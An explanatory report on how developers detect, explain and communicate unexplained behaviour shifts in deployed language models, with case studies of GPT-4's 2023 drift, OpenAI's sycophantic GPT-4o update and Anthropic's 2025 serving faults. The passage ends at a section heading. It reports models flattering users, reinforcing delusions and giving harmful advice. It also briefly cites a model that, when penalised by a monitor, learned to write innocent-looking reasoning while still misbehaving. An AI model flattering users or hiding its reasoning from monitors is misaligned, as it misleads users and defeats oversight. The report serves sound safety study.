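# Communicating uncertainty about unexplained behaviour in deployed AI systems to decision makers

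## What developers measure, and what it takes to explain a change

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the developer's laboratory already use. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and increasingly operate software in response to a request. Developers test these models before release and keep measuring them afterwards. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that testing before release is not enough because controlled tests leave out most of what real users do, and because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

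Sometimes one of these measurements changes sharply and nobody yet knows why. Someone still has to decide whether to keep the system running, withdraw it, tell the public or write a rule, and that person usually has not looked at the data and could not analyse it. The people who examined the data have to explain what they saw and how much of it they do not understand.

Developers often do not know what caused a change in a language model's behaviour, because nobody writes that behaviour line by line. Training adjusts many numerical parameters, hundreds of billions in some models, and according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, developers often cannot match a single parameter to a single trait. A change they make for one purpose can therefore alter other behaviour.

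In this report, a signal is any quantity that someone tracks to see how a model is behaving, such as a complaint rate or a test score. Its baseline is its earlier level and normal variation, and a shift is a change larger than that variation. The cause of a shift is the change in training, software, prompts, users or measurement without which the shift would not have happened. A decision maker is someone who has the authority to launch, pause, disclose or regulate but does not personally analyse the signal.

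### Five kinds of signal

User feedback consists of ratings, complaints and users' choices between two answers. It comes from real use and can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, but it cannot show whether the model or its users have changed. When complaints about OpenAI's GPT-4 spread in mid-2023, the programmer Willison (2023) thought the more likely explanation was that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the model's flaws.

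Output statistics are calculated from the text itself, such as its average length, the share of requests that the model refuses, or how often a word appears. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes recording the initial distribution of a model's responses, then measuring how far later responses have moved from that record or from the previous period. The choice of comparison matters because a model that drifts a little every month may never differ much from last month's version and still end up far from the one that passed the tests. These statistics show that the text has changed, but not that the model has, because users who ask for different things get different text.

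An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score a model. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in the score cannot come from a change in what users ask. However, the score does not measure performance on requests outside the set, and the test setting may differ from the product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the programming interface that businesses and most researchers use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour (flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions, harmful advice) through the API as on the website, although OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating the website's model. The sample was small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and setting.

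A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. It can reveal a plan that the final answer does not show, but it may be incomplete or misleading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model in training whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving and learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

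Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a concept from them. In his own experiments, Kaplan trained a small reasoning model further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. As the harmful share grew, the internal readings shifted steadily, but the answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. When he switched off the reasoning step, the same model's answers shifted too. Outside evaluators of closed models cannot take such readings, and a shift in the readings does not by itself show that users will notice anything.

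### From a measurement to an explanation

Suppose complaints about long-winded answers double in the week after an update. To explain the increase, a team has to confirm that the shift is real, find where it occurs, identify the change that triggered it, show how that change produced it, and then test the whole explanation.

Confirming a shift means ruling out chance and the measuring instrument. Perhaps the complaint button moved to a more visible place on the screen. Kaplan poses the statistical half of the problem with a rise in a model's rate of misaligned answers (roughly, answers that a well-behaved model would not give) from 0.4% to 0.9%. Whether to believe the rise depends on how many answers lie behind it. With 1,000 answers on each side, the count went from 4 to 9, and the standard error of the difference, a measure of how large a gap chance alone typically produces, is

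$$\sqrt{\frac{0.004 \times 0.996}{1000} + \frac{0.009 \times 0.991}{1000}} \approx 0.0036$$

The gap of 0.005 is then about 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to rely on. With 10,000 answers on each side, it would be 4.4 standard errors and hard to dismiss as chance. Both figures assume that the answers are independent. Where many test questions are paraphrases of one another, as in Kaplan's tests, the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of independent answers.

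A more direct check is to draw two samples from the same unchanged model and measure how much they differ, which Kaplan calls a null test. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes measurements of this sort on two models, with 20 or 30 runs of each prompt, some repeated word for word and others slightly reworded. Kaplan also says that when a test finds no change, analysts should report how large a change it could have missed, which they often leave out.

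A score can also change because the tool that measures it has changed. Many monitoring systems use a second AI model as a judge to score the first model's answers. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, logs which judge scored each run because the company behind the judge might replace it without notice. Without such a log, nobody would know whether a drop in the score came from the system under test or from a new judge.

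To locate the shift, the team needs to find out which users, versions and settings it affects. If the long answers appear only in the phone app, the team can set aside every change that touched only the website. Running two versions on the same requests narrows the search further. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple statistic for this comparison: the share of requests on which successive versions produce a different outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the matter to a person. Someone should read the requests whose outcome changed, but a value above zero does not prove a failure, since an update may change outcomes for the better. The statistic misses every case in which both versions answer but the answers differ in content.

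Comparison with a model whose behaviour is stable can help to locate a change in another model. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results of October 2025 with an earlier run of the same prompts from August. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour, and by October the balance had reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results had hardly changed with the same prompts and the same AI judge, so a fault in the test is a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues could tell that something behind the name "ChatGPT-5" had changed, but not what it was.

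Developers usually start looking for a trigger with a dated list of every change to the training data, the reward signal (the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise), the standing instructions they place before each conversation, the serving software, and the user base. Timing is weak evidence when four of these changed in the same week. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one, gives better evidence because the version is the only systematic difference between the two groups. But if the new version combines four changes, the test can show that the combination had an effect without showing which change was responsible.

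If the team suspects a new reward signal, it still has to show how that signal could lengthen answers. Perhaps human graders preferred longer answers, the reward signal reflected that preference, and the model learned to write at length. Each step is a separate claim that someone can check. For the first, they could sort the graders' scores by answer length.

An account can fit every known fact and still be wrong, so the team has to test it in ways that could disprove it. Developers can try to reproduce the effect by training an older model with the suspect reward, or to remove it by training the new model without that reward. They can also use the account to predict something nobody has checked yet. For example, if graders who worked in Japanese did not prefer longer answers, the model's Japanese answers should have stayed short. Researchers can also change the model's internals and see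 whether the behaviour changes. They can do this by steering, which adds or removes a feature (a direction in the activations that they have linked to a concept), or by ablation, which removes one component.

A team can stop after any of these steps and still have an exact number to report. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals, but explicitly did not examine why the model changed. OpenAI had a count of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers months before it knew the cause. A decision maker cannot tell from a precise figure whether the team completed one step or five unless someone tells them.

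### How an average moves while the model stays the same

A change in the mix of conversations can cause a false alarm that no check for random noise will detect. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on some signal in role-play conversations and 0.1 in coding, and that role-play makes up 10% of traffic and coding the rest. The average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. If role-play grows to 20% of traffic, the average becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. That is a rise of 29%, although the model behaves exactly as before in each kind of conversation.

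The arithmetic generalises. Write $w_i$ for the share of traffic in group $i$ and $s_i$ for that group's score, so that the average is the sum of $w_i s_i$ over all groups. The change in the average then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta S = \sum_i \bar{s}_i\,\Delta w_i + \sum_i \bar{w}_i\,\Delta s_i$$

Here Δ means "after minus before" and a bar means the average of the two periods. The sum on the left is the change in mix, and the sum on the right is the change within the groups. If role-play's share doubles, as in the earlier example, and its score also rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the average goes from 0.14 to 0.20. The change in mix accounts for 0.045 of that 0.06 rise, and the change within role-play accounts for the other 0.015. A headline figure of "up 43%" would be correct, but three quarters of the increase would come from changes in who was using the product and for what.

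The same arithmetic can hide a real change. If role-play fell back from 20% to 10% of traffic while the coding score rose by almost half, from 0.10 to 0.144, the average would stay at about 0.18, triggering no alarm. Kaplan had a related problem when he averaged over kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of traffic. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dimensions of alignment did not change, although two of the dimensions had clearly shifted.

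The split depends on the groups that the analyst chose. A change of mix inside "role-play", such as a shift to longer conversations or darker stories, will show up as a change within the group. The developer may still be responsible for a change of mix, since an update that makes the model a livelier companion may itself attract role-players. The split does show where to look next, because retraining will do little about a rise that came from new users. Developers can also avoid the problem by scoring both versions on the same fixed requests, but those scores will not show what new users are doing.

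### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

An early dispute about a deployed language model arose from a similarly flawed test set, whose composition determined the result. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford University and Matei Zaharia of the University of California, Berkeley, released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI kept available as fixed snapshots. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American reported that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June. Journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and some users took the result as proof of what they had suspected for months.

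Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, choosing products of two primes with no factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June GPT-4 almost always answered that it was composite. In most cases neither version did the divisions, even when it had listed the divisors to try. Because "yes" was always correct in the original test, the change in GPT-4's default guess looked like a collapse in ability. GPT-3.5's default had changed in the opposite direction, so it appeared to improve.

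Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which it acquires in long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning can alter. They saw plenty of evidence that behaviour had changed but none that capability had declined.

Later versions of the paper report different figures. The abstract of the 2024 journal version, reprinted by Price (2024) in *Journal Article*, reports that GPT-4 told primes from composites with 84% accuracy in March and 51% in June. The test now included all sorts of composites, many of them easy because more than half of all composite numbers are even. So the 84% does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had tested only hard composites when they called all four models "equally awful". A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an evenly divided set. The June version scored about that, and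 the March version scored well above it. The repaired test therefore still shows a real shift, which is smaller than the headlines reported but more than a switch from one constant guess to another.

The coding test had a similar result. Chen, Zaharia and Zou first counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as the model had written it, and GPT-4's score fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at writing programs but worse at following the instructions for how to present them. The change still broke products that ran the output automatically.

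The researchers partly explained the change. Their prompt told the model to think step by step, and in June GPT-4 tended to skip the steps and answer only yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this but thought it mattered little, because even when the model wrote out the steps, they contained no real calculation. Nobody outside OpenAI could say which change in training caused the new behaviour. In Scientific American, Kapoor speculated that the fine-tuning data had come to contain fewer primes, and Kathy McKeown of Columbia University speculated that a push for safety had had side effects. OpenAI had acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse, but it declined to comment on the paper. Willison thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story.

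In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) used the episode to introduce general problems in evaluating language models. The prime-number test had problems with both prompt sensitivity, where a result reflects the wording of the prompt more than any lasting property of the model, and construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

### Reading, cause and consequence

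"GPT-4 is getting worse" combines three claims, each with its own uncertainty: whether the measurement is right, what caused the change, and what follows from it. In 2023 there was strong evidence that the two snapshots answered differently. For example, the June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of opinion questions differently from the earlier version, while two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% or 7.0%. The evidence that the prime-number test had measured mathematical ability was poor. What had caused the change inside OpenAI remained guesswork. The consequences depended on the user, and ranged from almost none to a product that no longer worked.

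Confidence about one of these does not justify confidence about the others. Kaplan knows what caused the drift in his models because he produced it himself, but two small models and a set of test questions cannot show how the same drift would affect users of a commercial product. Kirgis and colleagues found a large change in behaviour that plainly matters to vulnerable users, but they had no access to its cause. Sometimes the reading itself is doubtful, but the possible consequence is grave enough to act on, as with a handful of reports that a chatbot has encouraged self-harm.

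Not every action needs all three answers. A developer can return to the previous version without knowing which training change caused the problem, as long as the fault lies in the new version. If it lies in the AI judge or in a new group of users, rolling back will not help. Developers therefore need to locate the shift before they decide to roll back, and they need to know its cause to make a lasting repair. Rao and colleagues record that one participant in NIST's workshops on monitoring called the measurement and recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

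### Who has to decide

At the developer, an executive or launch committee decides whether to release a model, hold it, or withdraw one already in use. Their main question is often whether waiting a week for better evidence would do more harm than acting on a false alarm. Whoever has authority over public statements must decide what to disclose and when. An early explanation may turn out to be wrong, but silence may look like concealment once the cause becomes public.

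Business customers who build on a model decide whether to keep using it, stay on an older snapshot while the developer still offers one, or switch supplier. They can see their own product fail but not what changed upstream. The developer may not know how customers use the model unless they report back. Rao and colleagues found this gap in the literature on transparency.

Officials decide whether to demand information, warn the public, restrict a product or write a general rule, but they have the least access to the data. Activity logs may contain personal information that the law does not allow a company to share without consent, and the company's privacy promises to business customers can prevent it from sharing the rest. An official may therefore have to judge a change in a system's behaviour from the developer's summary.

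Even when the signal reaches the right person, they may not know what to do next. Participants in the same workshops said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and one added that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

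## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025: good metrics against testers' unease

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far more than before, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The company's evaluations had looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's testers had said something felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it four days later.

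OpenAI described the episode in two posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, at the end of the same week, the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, includes some of what the posts leave out. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously.

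### How OpenAI trained and reviewed the update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, teams test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into a single candidate. They train the model first on examples of ideal answers and then through reinforcement learning, with separate reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

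Each candidate then goes through several checks. OpenAI evaluates its maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talk to the model at length in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in April 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, an A/B test with a small number of users records their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers, and how they use the product. An outside commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, points out that red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, was not automatic for an ordinary update.

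According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of the April update and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. The team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and its praise over the top.

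The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy in HH. The accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem without entering it in the formal review. The difference matters because someone can test for a named fault within days, while a launch committee can do much less with a general feeling that something is off.

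OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

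Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow.

OpenAI took both steps before it knew which training change was responsible. It could change the prompt quickly, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later explained that system prompts affect a model's answers less than changes in training do. The rollback replaced the model itself with a release from late March, which staff called GG. This was a weakness because Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back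 further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

The baseline had therefore already moved before the April update. Both of OpenAI's posts describe the restored version as more balanced. That was fair compared with HH, but neither post mentions that the restored version was also sycophantic.

### Why the tests did not detect the flattery

No evaluation in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, so the good scores were no evidence that it was low. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made any of this work a condition of release. Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

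Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have had a test for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asked what such a test would have shown. The score would still have had to be high enough to worry someone, and before April nobody had set a level of sycophancy that would stop a launch.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being flattered. It also counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the April update had introduced as a reward signal in training. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in such a test, whether or not its answers have become more useful. The test was therefore weak evidence against the testers' concern, since a sycophantic model and a better one could both have passed it.

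Averages from a small trial can also miss harm to a few people. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and even if a new version harmed all seven, the average rating would barely change.

### What probably caused it

In its fuller post, OpenAI explained the cause with varying degrees of confidence. It stated as fact that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and added the new reward signal based on users' ratings. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in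 check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Some invented figures show how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a plain one, while signals based on users' approval score it 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer comes out behind:

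$$0.80 \times (-0.2) + 0.20 \times 0.5 = -0.06$$

Suppose that each of three changes takes five percentage points of weight from the main signal. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.025 lower than the other answer. With all three, it scores 0.045 higher, and training starts to favour flattery. A team that tested each change separately would not have seen this reversal.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler and firmer account, in which OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They do not say how the teams established this. OpenAI does not report in either of its posts that anyone retrained HH without the new reward signal, or without any of the other changes, to see whether the flattery disappeared. The April changes also cannot explain why GG was already sycophantic in March. One possible reason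 is that GPT-4o had learned heavily from users' choices between pairs of answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*.

Later research has tested parts of the mechanism on other models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees with a false belief before this training, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the training. When $\beta$ is small, the change in that probability is approximately

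$$\beta \, p(1-p)\,\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ are the average rewards for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. Sycophancy rises if agreement earns more on average, and it rises most in a model that was undecided. For the same gap in reward, a model that agreed half the time would shift about thirteen times as much as one that agreed 2% of the time.

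Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request rates the answer, because people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up data come from people rating answers to their own requests.

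*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), examined three public datasets of human choices between answers and found that people do not always favour agreement. In one dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The other two had gaps of 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps across the datasets were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

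This weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them, though the collection most like ChatGPT's ratings gives that explanation more support. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, the gap reached 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, which recruits raters from five countries to study differences in values, the gap was slightly negative for the same kind of claim. A company that wants to train on approval therefore needs to know who its raters are and what they are approving.

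The Meta study also found that the effect of a small bias in a reward grows with training. The researchers trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose scoring instructions either emphasised a value, such as supportiveness, or favoured its opposite. After 10 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the others, and after 1,000 steps 2.95 points more often. The researchers had picked values they expected to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions.

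Memory now seems a more likely cause than OpenAI suggested. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, so how large the effect is with ChatGPT's memory feature remains unknown. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and parts of it hold in other models, but nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed.

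### Launching or waiting

A simple sum helps to judge the launch decision without relying on hindsight. Suppose that a serious fault would cost 50 units, counting harm to users, lost trust and repairs, and that a delay long enough to catch it would cost 2. If $p$ is the probability that the update has such a fault, launching has an expected cost of $50p$. Waiting costs 2 whether or not there is a fault. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

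$$50p > 2, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 4\%$$

This calculation assumes that the delay would certainly reveal the fault. If it had only an even chance of doing so, waiting would be worthwhile only if the probability of a fault were above 8%. The calculation also assumes that the 50 units already allow for any harm a quick rollback would prevent. If a rollback would limit the damage to 10 units, the threshold would rise to 20%, which is one reason why software companies release early and repair later. That reasoning works poorly for harm that a rollback cannot undo, such as a delusion that the chatbot has encouraged. It also treats all the losses as falling on one party, although the company bears most of the loss from a delay and users bear much of the harm from a fault.

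A decision maker can use the sum without a precise probability by asking the testers whether they would put the chance of a serious fault below one in 25. Otherwise, a worry like "slightly off" tends to drop out of the decision, because a launch review compares scores and this worry has none. Leaving it out has the same effect as setting $p$ to zero, which favours launching however much harm a fault would do. The loss from waiting is easier to state because a product team can estimate how much usage it would lose. Engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 also had a concern that they could not quantify.

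Still, a company that stopped for every tester's doubt would release very little. Some experienced tester will dislike almost any change of tone, and many sound updates would wait for nothing. How much weight a doubt deserves depends on how often testers raise one about updates that turn out well. Suppose that 2% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers express unease about 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. Once they have expressed it, the probability of a fault is

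$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.20} \approx 5.8\%$$

This is above the 4% threshold, although the testers' unease would still be mistaken about 16 times out of 17. If half of all sound updates made them uneasy, the probability would be only 2.4%, and OpenAI would do better to launch. A company can find out which case applies by recording testers' doubts before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

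The good A/B result should not have lowered the estimated risk much, because a flattering model would also have passed. The best argument for launching is that a delay might have found nothing, since testers who could not say what was wrong could not suggest what to test. That argument fails if the Model Behavior team had already named sycophancy, as the Times's sources say. In that case, targeted testing would have taken only a few days, and OpenAI should have waited.

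### The short explanation and the fuller one

OpenAI's first public explanation attributed the problem to a single mistake. The company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and "as a result" the model became overly supportive but disingenuous. OpenAI did not mention there that testers had been uneasy, that users had liked the new version in an A/B test, or that anyone had weighed these findings against each other, so readers could conclude that the company had received no warning.

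Willison (2025) called this first post "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage. It described the decision to launch and admitted that it was "the wrong call". It was also less certain about the cause than the first post, although OpenAI had had more time to investigate. What the first post said may have been correct, but a decision maker who read only that post would have come away with a simpler explanation, and more confidence in it, than OpenAI expressed a few days later.

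OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. Users who noticed a change in ChatGPT that weekend had little information to check their impressions against.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In the fuller post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

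OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. In the GPT-5 system card, released in August 2025, it reported that the last GPT-4o model scored 0.145 on its sycophancy evaluation and the new default model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. These tests measured sycophancy as well as whether people liked the answers. The card does not give the underlying rate, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was before or after. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If a similar grader produced the published results, those results have the same weakness as the April trial, because the model had been trained on something close to the test.

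OpenAI also began to publish more about smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August version of the default model with the one launched on 3 October and introduces new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another pre-release check that the company had added by June 2026, in which staff replay past conversations with a candidate model and look at how it responds. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before they saw the real results.

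Such a replay would give reviewers realistic evidence about flattery before launch, provided someone had told the grader to look for it. It would be weaker evidence of how a user and a new model would influence each other over weeks, because users had the original conversations with an older model.

Outsiders will find it harder to check the promise to block launches on qualitative signals, because an update that OpenAI holds back normally gets no system card. The commercial pressure that favoured HH also persisted. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

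## Claude's declining answers in 2025 and 2026: complaints with several causes at once

In August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, users complained for weeks that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Both times, Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes that overlapped in time and reached different users. It therefore had no single update to withdraw, whereas OpenAI could undo most of the harm from its April 2025 update by withdrawing it. Both times, Anthropic had also offered an explanation before it knew about all three changes.

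### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip and sells it directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company traced the 2025 faults to this serving system, not to the models' training.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured these servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

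These percentages understate how many people encountered the fault. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Someone who sends 36 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, has a 30% chance of at least one failure. In practice the chances were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people had a whole bad session while others noticed nothing.

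On 25 August a second fault, a configuration error, reached the servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude writes one token at a time, after calculating how probable each candidate is. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

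The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). The code triggered a hidden error in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Anthropic confirmed that the error affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5. The postmortem does not give the share of requests that the second and third faults affected.

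Because the faults overlapped, any single repair was hard to judge. Anthropic ended the corruption in Opus on 28 August, and the next day negative reports about Claude spiked because of the misrouting. Anyone who judged the repair by total complaints would have concluded that it had failed.

### The workaround that engineers removed

The compiler error had a longer history. To write each token, Claude's software finds the most probable candidates and picks one of them at random. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the candidates when they had set the model to avoid randomness, and they added a workaround.

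In August 2025 the engineers found what looked like the cause. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed, so two parts of the calculation could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and, believing they had fixed the root cause, took out the workaround.

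The mismatch was real, but the software also had another fault. To save time, it used an approximate method for finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The workaround had been hiding that error too, so the repair exposed users to it.

The engineers' explanation accounted for the symptom they had seen but did not rule out a second cause. They could have tested for one before the launch by removing the workaround and running every model at many batch sizes. Even that test might have missed the second cause, because the error came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

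Anthropic rolled back new code on Sonnet 4 without establishing that it had caused the problem there. Despite a long investigation, its engineers could not reproduce on Sonnet 4 the error they had confirmed on Haiku 3.5, where they rolled back the code on 4 September. They also rolled it back on the older Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the error.

This was reasonable, because failing to reproduce an intermittent fault is weak evidence that it is absent. Suppose the engineers had thought it equally likely that Sonnet 4 did or did not have the error, and that their tests had a 40% chance of catching it if it was there. After a clean test, the probability of an error would still be

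$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5} = 37.5\%$$

Rolling back also had little downside. Anthropic later switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and described the loss of efficiency as minor.

### Why tests and ratings showed so little

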